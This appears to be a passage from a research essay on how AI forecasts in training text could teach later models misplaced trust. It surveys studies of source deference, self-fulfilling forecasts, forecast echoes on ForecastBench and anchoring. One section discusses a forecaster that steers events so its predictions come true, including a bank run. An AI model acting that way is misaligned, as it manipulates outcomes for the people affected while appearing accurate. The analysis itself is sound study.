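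The label "AI forecast" is also much broader than a random tag. Suppose half of the AI forecasts in the training text come from systems whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time, and half from systems whose 80% forecasts come true 60% of the time. A model that learned only about the label would expect an 80% forecast from any AI to come true 70% of the time, which is too low for the better calibrated systems and too high for the others. It could lower its loss by learning about each system separately, but only if the text names the systems and gives enough outcomes for each. A new system has no outcomes yet, so the model may judge it by the general label. This doesn't settle whether the model also applies that label to its own forecasts.

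### Whom current models believe

Several studies from 2026 measure which sources models believe when the information is in the prompt. They show how models treat labels such as "expert" or "algorithm" and how models use a track record they are given. The studies do not show that the models learned this behaviour from forecast records.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) yes-or-no questions and told them how a group of "friends", "experts" or "LLMs" (large language models) had supposedly answered. The group's answer was always unanimous and was right half the time whatever the label, so it carried no useful information.

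The label still had a large effect. When nine respondents all gave the wrong answer, the models gave the same answer this often:

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The models would have got some of these questions wrong anyway, especially the moral ones, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either column alone. Friends had about the same influence as other models.

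In a second test, the models received conflicting answers from one person and one other AI model. They rarely changed their own answer, but when they did, they moved towards a human expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question, and towards a friend only 28% to 40% of the time. So expertise swayed the models, but being human didn't help on its own. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that the models may have learned to defer to experts when developers trained them to follow instructions and cooperate with users.

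In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) found that models' stated trust in algorithms contradicted their behavior. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. Calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" made the difference larger.

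They also gave the models ten predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm and the actual outcomes, which is close to a small forecast record. One of the two predictors was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet $100 on which would get the next prediction right. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, but the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict student performance or whether an offender would commit another crime. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, with no clear choice in the rest.

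When Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 models, the contradiction had largely disappeared. The average ratings of humans and algorithms were now close, and the models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. They also used the record much better. According to the fitted statistical models, the chance that one of the smaller models would correctly bet on a stronger human rose from about 31% to 93%. The bets still slightly favored algorithms, but this could be chance (p = 0.06). A successor may therefore handle a short, complete record well, but it is less clear how it would handle one scattered across its training text, where many forecasts have no outcome beside them.

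AI forecasts also come with exact numbers, which can make a source look more credible than it is. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates. In one case, most of the sources put a company's customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst said 49%, with a margin of error of ±0.03 percentage points. That margin is impossible for a survey of 2,400 customers, where it would be about 2 points.

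When Pradhan and Goley showed the models this kind of claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time. But in the conversation they mostly accepted it. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, moved 67% of the way from the other sources' average to the lone source when that source's statistics were impossible, and 68% when they were valid. Across all the models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Some errors were harder to spot, and in the marketing case even the best model identified the specific error only 23% of the time.

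Telling the models to check the statistics reduced their trust in valid numbers as well. Pradhan and Goley conclude that no instruction made the models properly selective. That slightly understates the result for Claude Opus 4.5, because a detailed checklist reduced its reliance on impossible statistics about twice as much as its reliance on valid ones. The study also found that numbers weren't enough to convince the models without a plausible account of how the source had obtained them. Many AI forecasts have both, since competitions such as Metaculus's require a written explanation. But the experiment didn't vary the precision of forecasts, so it doesn't show that a model would find "81.3%" more convincing than "about 80%".

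A source's popularity can influence a language model more than its reliability does. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a news site had given a different answer. They used 132 real sites, chosen to separate popularity from reliability. Across about 670,000 trials, the models responded roughly twice as strongly to popularity as to reliability, although neither had much effect. Newer and larger models, up to GPT-5, were no better at favouring the reliable sites. If models treat AI systems in the same way, they could give extra weight to a well-known system's forecasts regardless of its record.

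Some models don't adjust their trust in a source much even when the prompt states how reliable it is. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models with wrong answers from a source described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Google's Gemma followed the wrong answer in 1.3% of cases when the source was described as 20% reliable and in 58.6% when it was described as 90% reliable. A Claude model went from 2.6% to 20.3%, while GPT-5.4 changed relatively little. A model that is sure of the right answer has good reason to ignore even a source that is 90% reliable, so a small adjustment isn't necessarily a mistake.

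The best recent models can use evidence about a partner well when they know the rules. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 simulated collaborations in which the model had to decide three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work or pay for some other safeguard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 314 of them (96.9%). The other six did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of the scenarios, and often paid for protection they didn't need. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, checked its partner's work in 29 of 32 scenarios where checking wasn't worth the cost. But each scenario spelled out how the partner's performance could change and what every choice would cost, and old forecasts on the web rarely come with that information.

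## Why a good record can reflect influence instead of foresight

A forecast can come true because the forecaster anticipated the event or because people acted on the forecast. Researchers can rarely tell which from ordinary data, because forecasts and events both change when the facts change. To measure influence by itself, they need a forecast that changed for some reason other than a change in the facts.

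### An upgrade without good news

A credit rating is a rough forecast of whether a borrower will repay. The rating agency Moody's had rated American cities and other local governments on a separate scale, but in 2010 it moved them onto the scale it used for companies and countries. Many received a higher rating although nothing about their finances had changed. Others received no upgrade, so economists could compare the two groups.

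The upgrades had real effects. Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017), in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, found that upgraded governments could borrow more and therefore spent more. They estimated that each extra dollar of spending raised local income by $1.90, and that each new job cost about $20,000 a year. In a 2015 version of the paper, they also reported that upgraded governments' borrowing costs fell relative to those of other governments. Cunha, Ferreira and Silva, in *Can Credit Rating Agencies Affect Election Outcomes?*, found that incumbents in upgraded places became more likely to win re-election.

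A city with cheaper credit and a stronger economy is presumably less likely to default, so the higher ratings may have partly caused the lower default risk they predicted. But these findings cover borrowing, jobs and votes, not how many defaults the upgrades prevented.

Researchers disagree about why investors responded. *Credit ratings and the cost of municipal financing* concludes that investors still rely on ratings to judge risk. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* replies that most of the upgrades contained little news, because Moody's had discussed the purpose of the change as early as 2002 and published the conversion rule in advance. On this view, investors were reacting to the label, which would mean that a forecast can change outcomes without adding any information.

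Credit ratings have a role in financial regulation that AI forecasts lack, so AI forecasts may not have effects of the same size. The case shows only that a forecast can have large effects when many people with money act on it.

### Whether AI forecasts have had any influence

The most closely related study of AI forecasts looked for influence on other forecasters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) collected 568 resolved Metaculus questions and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability on each. For the 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the human crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after February 1, 2023.

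The crowd had moved towards the models' numbers, with a correlation of 0.20. But people learn more about a question as time passes, so their forecasts tend to move towards the truth, and the models' numbers may be close to the truth as well. Spiro therefore estimated both effects together:

change in crowd forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier crowd forecast) + β₂ × (AI forecast − earlier crowd forecast)

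The movement towards the truth was clear (β₁ = 0.061). The additional movement towards the models was small and could easily be due to chance (β₂ = 0.023, p = 0.36). If the crowd had been at 50% and the models at 80%, a β₂ of 0.023 would mean the models moved the crowd by about 0.7 percentage points.

This is weak evidence that there was no influence. The 95% confidence interval for β₂ runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the shift in that example could have been as large as 2.2 points. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. Spiro estimates that a better test would need about 500 questions.

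Metaculus users also had little reason to defer to AI. Their combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.084 on the full set of questions, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. Because Metaculus combines forecasts using a type of median, a few users who copied a chatbot would hardly have changed the result.

Spiro also ran the models in 2025, when their training text could already have contained the answers, and flagged 27% of the 568 questions as likely cases of this. A model that has seen the answer tends to give numbers closer to the truth, which makes its influence harder to separate from the truth's. The models' numbers are only a stand-in for what ChatGPT told people in early 2023.

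Even a clear result would have shown an effect on opinion, not on events, because Metaculus users can change their forecasts about a bank without affecting its deposits.

Similar forecasts aren't evidence of influence either. Spiro found that the three models tended to make the same errors, and that the human crowd had overestimated roughly the same kinds of events before ChatGPT existed. The models probably learned these tendencies from human writing. But the comparison used only five subject areas, so the resemblance could be partly luck.

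Betting markets may be a better guide to how a public probability affects behaviour. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that a market price matters most when it is public, credible and lasting, and when people are trying to guess what others will do. Harbour Bank's depositors were in that situation. But Nechepurenko also cites earlier research by Rothschild and Malhotra, which found that the effects of public forecasts are mixed and often overstated. Politicians, donors and journalists seem to respond more than ordinary voters.

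Nechepurenko's examples come from Polymarket's prices in the 2024 US presidential election. Donald Trump's price rose by 11 percentage points immediately after the June debate, but within four hours it was only 2 points above its starting level. It rose similarly after the attempt to assassinate him in July, and that rise lasted. Nechepurenko predicts that the second rise had more effect on donors and the press, but bases this on the pattern of trading, without data on what donors or journalists did.

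Forecasts about AI may also affect how it develops. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and so may speed up development. They compare this to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry adopted that rate as a target, and Gordon Moore later called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The argument is plausible, but Sarma and colleagues do not measure the effect.

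Some AI forecasts probably influence outcomes much more than others. People in Niger are unlikely to read an anonymous ForecastBench entry that predicts the number of protests there. A well-known AI's forecast about a troubled bank could have far more effect, and journalists would be more likely to write about it afterwards.

### Two forecasters with the same score

Foresight is the accuracy a forecast would have had if nobody had seen it. A forecaster with no foresight can have the same record as one with a lot.

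Suppose forecaster A can tell which events have an 80% chance and which have a 20% chance, and publishes those numbers. Forecaster B covers events that would all have a 50% chance if nobody published a forecast. For each event, B flips a coin to decide whether to publish 80% or 20%, but people react so strongly to the forecast that the event's chance becomes the number B published.

Both forecasters are calibrated, so both have a Brier score of 0.16, the same as the forecaster whose 80% forecasts came true eight times out of ten.

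If A also gives each number half the time, the two records look the same however long they get, so a reader can't tell from them which forecaster had foresight.

Now suppose that both forecasters put their next forecasts in sealed envelopes. These are silent forecasts, meaning that they reach nobody who could act on them and so cannot affect the outcome. A still scores 0.16. B's events now happen half the time whatever B writes down, so errors of 0.04 and 0.64 are equally common and B scores

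0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34

This is worse than the 0.25 that B would get by always saying 50%.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if nobody sees the forecast | 80% or 20% | 50% |
| Chance after publication | 80% or 20% | Whatever B forecast |
| Score when people see the forecasts | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Score when nobody sees them | 0.16 | 0.34 |

A successor trained on both records would have no basis for rating A as more reliable than B. It might rely on one of B's silent forecasts, or imitate B and give confident answers about events it has no information about.

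B needs a lot of influence to look this good. If publication moved the chance only halfway to B's number, events B forecast at 80% would happen 65% of the time and B would score 0.25. Anyone who checked B's calibration would see that its forecasts were too extreme.

### How much extra trust a record can teach

Most forecasters probably fall somewhere between A and B. Let q be an event's chance if nobody sees the forecast, and let p be the published forecast. The influence strength, λ, is how far publication moves the chance towards the forecast, so the chance after publication is

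(1 − λ)q + λp

At λ = 0 the forecast has no effect, and at λ = 1 the chance becomes p. For Harbour Bank, q was 10% and p was 80%, so a λ of 0.5 would have raised the chance of a run to 45%.

A negative λ means that publishing a forecast moves the event's chance away from the forecast. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a forecast that a patient will soon return to hospital leads to extra care that prevents the return.

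A successor can learn from a record how much more likely events are when the AI's forecast is higher. For silent forecasts, this relationship has the slope

ρ = Cov(q, p) / Var(p)

Var(p), the variance, measures how much the forecasts differ from one another. Cov(q, p), the covariance, measures how much the chances rise and fall with the forecasts. If ρ is 0.4, events forecast 10 points higher are on average 4 points more likely. ρ is 1 for forecaster A and 0 for B.

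The outcomes of published forecasts follow the chance after publication instead of q. Its covariance with p is (1 − λ)Cov(q, p) + λVar(p). Dividing by Var(p) gives the slope that a successor would find in the record:

slope in the record = λ + (1 − λ)ρ

The difference between this slope and ρ is λ(1 − ρ), which is the excess trust that the record teaches.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
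| λ = −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 1 |
| λ = 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| λ = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 1 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With λ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.4, a successor learns a slope of 0.58 instead of 0.4. If the forecasts and the chances both average 50%, the successor will infer a 67% chance of the event from a silent 80% forecast, when the right figure is 62%. With λ = −0.3, it learns a slope of 0.22, gives the forecast too little weight, and infers a 57% chance.

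In that example, the wrong slope adds only about 0.003 to the successor's Brier score if the forecasts are always 80% or 20%. Trusting B's silent forecasts completely adds 0.09. A record is therefore most misleading when the forecaster has little foresight and a lot of influence.

The last column of the table shows that influence does not distort the slope when ρ is 1. If a forecaster's numbers are already right on average, pulling events towards them makes no overall difference. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves a related result for medicine. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, using it has not changed the pattern of outcomes, so it has not helped doctors make better decisions. The paper also shows that a model can harm a group of patients and still distinguish well between those at high and low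 risk, because the harm makes its predictions come true.

A slope of 0.58 is justified as long as people keep reacting to the forecasts in the same way. Someone deciding whether to leave money in Harbour Bank should take into account that other depositors have also seen the 80% figure. But it would be a mistake to place the same trust in silent forecasts, such as an AI's private answer about a foreign election, or to keep the old slope after the public has stopped paying attention.

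Influence can also hide a general bias. The probabilities Spiro collected were on average 7 to 14 percentage points too high, depending on the model. These were silent forecasts, because Spiro asked for them after the questions had closed. If a model's public forecasts were 10 points too high and λ were 0.3, publication would make the events 3 points more common, so the record would show a bias of only 7 points.

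### Patients whose treatment continued

Forecasts that decision-makers never see are hard to find when the forecasters work for them. When a patient remains unconscious after a cardiac arrest and doctors forecast a poor outcome, they and the family may decide to stop life support. The patient then dies, and the death appears to confirm the forecast.

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* illustrates this with an imagined 62-year-old patient, Hans, whose doctors expect him to have severe brain damage. Stopping his treatment may be reasonable, but if the doctors do so, nobody will find out whether they were wrong.

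In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what would have happened if treatment had continued. They asked 38 experts to review the cases of 1,431 patients from one registry. Most had died after doctors stopped life support because of the expected brain damage. The others had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors may have limited their treatment too.

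For 64% of the patients, at least one expert thought the chance of recovery had been 1% or more. All the reviewing experts agreed on this for only 16%. The estimates were usually low, and only 14% of patients had an expert who put the chance at 10% or more. The experts knew that these patients had died, which may have affected their answers.

Patients whose treatment continued provide a more direct test. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) studied 101 people in eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest (*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*). They left out anyone whose doctors had withdrawn life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of the 101 had a good outcome.

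One bad sign is the absence of certain reflexes in both eyes. Of the 29 patients who were tested for this in the first week and later did well, 5 had shown the sign. If their doctors had stopped treatment because of it, all five would probably have died, and their deaths would have made the test look more accurate.

Combining tests worked much better. None of the patients who did well had two or more bad signs within the first two weeks. This is evidence of foresight, but at most 33 patients could have shown the rule to be wrong, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%. The doctors also saw the test results, so the forecasts were not completely hidden from them.

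A record of only the deaths after treatment stopped could not separate these possibilities. The single eye test and the combination of tests would look equally reliable.

### Public forecasts that make themselves correct

The formula with λ assumes that people react equally strongly to every forecast, but real reactions may have a threshold. Suppose the chance of a run on Harbour Bank is 10% after any forecast below 50%, and 80% after any higher forecast. A forecaster could pass a calibration test by publishing either 10% or 80%, but publishing 80% would make a run eight times as likely.

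Morgenstern worried that a public forecast changes what it describes. Perdomo explains how Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed in 1954 that such a forecast can still be correct. They used a fixed-point theorem, which gives conditions under which a function must return some input unchanged.

Let g(p) be the result that follows if a forecaster publishes p, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the result, the graph of g has no jumps, so it must meet the line g(p) = p at least once. A forecast p at any such point will be correct if published.

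In an election, the forecast that proves accurate when published can differ from the one that would be accurate if kept private. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point above 50% in a published forecast adds a fifth of a point to the candidate's result. If a pollster publishes 52%, the candidate will get 52.4%, but if the pollster publishes 52.5%, the candidate will get exactly 52.5%.

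Voters sometimes react to such information. Before France changed the law, people in some overseas territories voted after exit polls from the mainland had shown who was likely to win. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015) estimate in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* that knowing the likely winner reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points. In a 2013 version, Morton and colleagues also reported that those who did vote were more likely to support the expected winner.

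The effect seems to depend on the setting. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* found that turnout fell less, by about 3 to 4 points, after Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before voting had ended. Neither estimate shows that exit polls changed who won.

The 1954 proofs showed that a correct public forecast exists, but not how to find it. They also required only that forecasts match outcomes on average. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn from experience to pass much stricter tests. Each test gives more weight to some forecasts, such as those about small banks, and checks whether forecasts and outcomes still match on average. After n events, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/√n, even when people's reactions change abruptly once a forecast crosses a threshold.

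Perdomo then shows that a forecaster can pass all these tests and still be useless. In the example, the event is always slightly more or less likely than the forecast:

- If the forecast is 50% or lower, the event's chance is one percentage point above the forecast.
- If the forecast is higher than 50%, the event's chance is one percentage point below it.

No single number is correct here, but the forecaster can choose at random between 50% and a very slightly higher number. Events happen 51% of the time after the first forecast and almost 49% of the time after the second, so the errors nearly cancel. The forecasts will therefore pass any test that treats almost identical forecasts in almost the same way.

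This forecaster says about 50% every time, so the forecasts explain none of the variation in the outcomes. The average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. If the forecaster had always said 0%, the event would have happened 1% of the time and the error would have been 0.01.

The record would not show this better option. When the forecaster says 50%, about half the events happen, and no other forecast would have scored noticeably better on them. A successor that learned from the record could easily conclude that the events were unpredictable. Perdomo calls a forecaster "performatively stable" if no alternative does better on the outcomes its own forecasts produced. Repeatedly adjusting forecasts until they are calibrated leads to this stability, but not necessarily to the lowest possible error.

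Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster must actively steer events, which follows if the only goal is a low error. But in the example, a forecast of 100% also has an error of 0.01, because it makes the event happen 99% of the time. If the event is a bank run, a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast that prevents it. Perdomo acknowledges that developers could instead choose a measure that also rewards good outcomes.

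### Estimating influence from past forecasts

A successor could correct for influence if it could estimate λ from the record. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when this is possible. It starts with a case where the facts affect both the forecast and the outcome, and the forecast also affects the outcome. If the forecaster always gives the same number for the same facts, a successor cannot tell from the data how much of the outcome comes from the facts and how much from the forecast.

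Suppose an AI always forecasts a bank run with probability 0.8x, where x is the bank's weakness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the record shows that runs occur with probability 0.74x. The bank's weakness might contribute 0.5x and the forecast the other 0.24x (0.3 × 0.8x). But the weakness could also account for the full 0.74x. Data on more banks would fit both explanations equally well.

The AI could solve this problem by adding a small random amount to each forecast. Equally weak banks would then get different forecasts, and any average difference in what happened to them would be caused by the forecasts.

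Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found two ways to estimate influence without randomness, as long as the effects of the facts and the forecast add together. The first works if the facts affect the forecast in a more complicated way than they directly affect the outcome. They call such a forecasting model overparameterized. Suppose the AI's forecast is 0.4x + 0.4x², where x is weakness, and weakness directly affects the chance of a run only linearly. If that chance turns out to be 0.62x + 0.12x², the squared term must have come from the forecast, so the forecast's influence is 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.3.

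Influence can also be detected when the AI gives only a few possible answers, such as "warning" or "no warning". A bank just above the threshold for a warning is almost the same as a bank just below it. If bank runs are much more common just above the threshold, the warning probably caused the difference.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on US census data about income, to which they added a simulated influence of known strength. They trained a model to predict the outcomes from the facts and the old forecasts, then tested it on outcomes produced under a very different forecaster. When the old forecasts came from a fixed linear rule, the model used only those forecasts and none of the facts. It did badly under the new forecaster, and worse than a model trained without the old forecasts.

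The model did much better when the old forecasts contained random noise, depended on the facts in a more complicated way, or were rounded. It then separated the two effects and did about as well as a model trained under the new forecaster. With 200,000 examples, even a little noise was enough. But a language model would have to learn from scattered text rather than a clean table with a column for the forecast.

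Public records of AI forecasts meet one important condition because they include the forecasts themselves. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that few standard datasets include forecasts. The records are much weaker in other respects, since they seldom list all the facts the AI used, and its written explanation may mention only some of them.

Language models can give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. This accidental randomness would help separate influence from foresight only if people reacted to the particular number the model gave. On ForecastBench, hundreds of entries may answer similar questions, so it's often unclear which number could have affected anyone.

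The other two methods are also hard to apply to text from the web. Nobody has a simple and reliable formula for how economic or political facts lead to bank runs or wars, so researchers can't use a forecast's complexity to isolate its influence. Newspapers might create a threshold by reporting any forecast above 50% as a prediction that the event will happen, but a researcher would need many widely reported forecasts close to 50% to use it.

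There may also be no unaffected events to compare against unless someone withholds forecasts at random. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that a forecast about one case does not affect any other, but a forecast about Harbour Bank could also frighten depositors at the bank across the street.

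## Repeating an earlier forecast instead of forming a new one

Suppose Harbour Bank survives, and a year later someone asks a successor model how likely another bank run is. The successor answers 80%. It may have worked this out from the bank's latest accounts, or it may have repeated the 80% its predecessor published. The second case would be a forecast echo, a later forecast that repeats an earlier one without adding evidence.

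If the earlier forecast was good, a weak forecaster may score better by repeating it than by forming a new one. But anyone who treats the repeated forecast as a second opinion will overestimate the evidence. The later model also repeats any mistake in the original, and models after it may do the same.

### Adding accuracy to a given number

Two forecasters can reach 80% independently, so matching numbers don't prove that one repeated the other. A better test is whether the later forecast adds accuracy to the number the forecaster already had. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) measures this by combining the two forecasts.

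Let g be the earlier forecast, f the later one and y the outcome (1 or 0). The mixture is g + w(f − g), with the weight w that gives the lowest average Brier score. The improvement over using g alone is

(E[(f − g)(g − y)])² / E[(f − g)²]

where E means the average over all questions. Tiwari and colleagues call this the combination value. It is zero if the later forecaster changes nothing, and also if the changes have no relation to the earlier forecaster's errors.

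Suppose an AI gives 80% to ten events and only six happen, for a Brier score of 0.28. A model that repeats 80% every time also scores 0.28 and adds nothing, while one that answers 60% scores 0.24. For the 60% model, the numerator is (−0.04)² and the denominator is 0.04, so the combination value is 0.04, the full difference between the two scores.

Combining a forecast with a less accurate one can still improve it. Tiwari and colleagues tested four open models, versions of Llama 3 and gpt-oss, on 4,974 resolved questions that already had an outside forecast, usually from a market or a human crowd. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than the outside forecasts' score. Combining the models' forecasts with the outside forecasts still improved on the outside forecasts alone by 3.35%, and the models helped more in markets with few traders.

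The models had made those forecasts without seeing the outside numbers. When the researchers showed them the numbers first, the combination value fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072, so seeing a good forecast roughly halved what the models could add to it.

Older models had a similar weakness. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate after they saw the median human forecast, but an unweighted average of the human and machine forecasts was even more accurate. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), averaging the human crowd's forecasts with an AI system's, with four times the weight on the crowd, improved the crowd's Brier score from 0.149 to 0.146.

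### The copier line

ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price for each market question, so Dominus could calculate the score of an entry that only copied these prices. Dominus calls this score the copier line.

On the benchmark's index, a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. An entry that matched the market price on the day forecasts were due would get 100 × (1 − √C), where C is the market price's average Brier score. In August 2026, C was 0.0769, which gives an index of 72.26.

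Nobody could get that score by copying, because the price in the prompt is ten days older. On 3,175 questions for which both prices are known, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Copying the older price therefore costs about 0.0076, and the copier line is

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) ≈ 70.93

ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without it. Without the price their median index was 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price it was 68.1. Across 2,916 matched pairs from 30 runs, the median gain per run was 15.66 points, and 29 of the 30 runs improved. (This differs slightly from 68.1 − 51.5 because a median of differences is not a difference of medians.)

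So almost all of the baseline models' skill on these questions came from the price, and they would have scored nearly three points higher if they had repeated it unchanged.

One reason may be that models avoid extreme answers. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' forecasts with the market prices given in their prompts. Most models stayed close to the market price, but Llama 4 Scout rarely went near 100% even when the price was almost there, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the same to a lesser extent. On ForecastBench, half the market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, so excessive caution would hurt a model's score there. Dominus did not test this explanation.

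Most other entries did no better than copiers. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below 70.93. Cassi's system was 5.67 points above that score, and the superforecasters were 4.67 points above it.

The more formal test, in which 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, uses the benchmark's adjusted score, which subtracts the error of a newer price than the one the entries saw. Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price they saw. An entry that copied that older price exactly would start about 0.0076 behind the newer one, so some of the 442 may have done no worse than copying. The results for Cassi and the superforecasters are a little more impressive, because they did better than a price they had not seen.

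Dominus warns that a forecast close to the market price wasn't necessarily copied from it. The anonymous entry "red-lizard" was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions, and "blue-turtle" on 58%. They might have copied the price in the prompt, looked up a live one, or independently reached a similar number, which is easy when the answer is almost certain. Their developers haven't published the prompts.

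People used the market price too. One superforecaster wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. The recorded forecast would be 36% whether that forecaster had checked the evidence before agreeing or had just repeated the market's number.

Improving on a market price is hard even for a system built to do so. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an AI agent that starts from the price, searches the web and keeps a running summary of the evidence for and against. On ForecastBench's market questions, the agent scored 83.8, compared with 81.5 for a baseline that just submits the price, a gap that could be due to chance. The agent clearly beat the baseline on all questions combined, but mainly because of the dataset questions, which have no market price to copy.

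### How strongly a number pulls

In psychology, anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic experiment, people saw a wheel of fortune land on 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw 65 gave higher estimates.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) repeated the experiment with six small open models, adding new questions and new pairs of numbers, each pair 55 points apart. The study calculated the probability each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, instead of collecting one answer per model. The models' average estimates mostly moved towards the anchor, but by very different amounts.

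Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran a similar test on newer models. Each of 50 factual questions came with a number that was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and in one version the prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator. Jhang's anchoring index is

ln(high estimate / low estimate) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

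An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors. If the anchors differ by a factor of 2.25 and the estimates by a factor of 1.5, the index is 0.5.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an index of about 0.95, so its estimates followed the random numbers almost completely. The larger gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had low indexes. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20, so it doesn't help every model.

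A model doesn't need an anchor when it can recall the answer. GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many questions correctly in a preliminary round that Jhang left it out of the formal anchoring tests. Its resistance to anchors may not carry over to forecasting, where nobody knows the answer yet. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research that supports this concern. In that research, low-confidence models were easy to anchor even when their answers were accurate, and confident models could resist an anchor even when wrong.

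Capable models can also be easy to anchor. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports an experiment in which models counted the errors in a passage, sometimes after the prompt had suggested a count. The suggestion changed GPT-5.4's count by 1.7 to 2.5 standard deviations, depending on whether the suggested count was too high, correct or too low. For two Gemini models the change was at most 0.35. The Gemini models kept missing errors even when the prompt gave the right count, so their resistance to the suggestion wasn't simply a sign of better judgment.

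Forecasts that start from an expert's number can look more plausible but be less accurate. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models the quarterly reports of US companies and asked about the next quarter's earnings per share. The models either forecast the figure directly or gave only an adjustment, which the researchers added to the average of analysts' forecasts. The adjusted forecasts fell within the range of the analysts' forecasts more often (59.5% instead of 41.1%), but they were further from the earnings that companies reported.

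### When the earlier forecast comes from an AI

Most of these experiments used human market prices, human forecasts or arbitrary numbers, so they apply to AI forecasts only by analogy. An AI's forecast could influence later models less. In Bajaj and Tiganj's tests with wrong answers, models followed a group of experts more often than a group of other models.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested a situation closer to that of a later model reading an earlier model's forecasts. They put GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro into groups of three to forecast 202 resolved Metaculus questions. Each model first answered alone, then answered again after seeing all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them.

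When the groups contained three different models with the same background information, the second round reduced the log loss of the group's median forecast from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4%. In groups of three copies of one model, the loss rose from 0.525 to 0.545, though this could be chance. So models can get some value from other AIs' forecasts, but apparently not from those of their own copies, which probably make the same mistakes.

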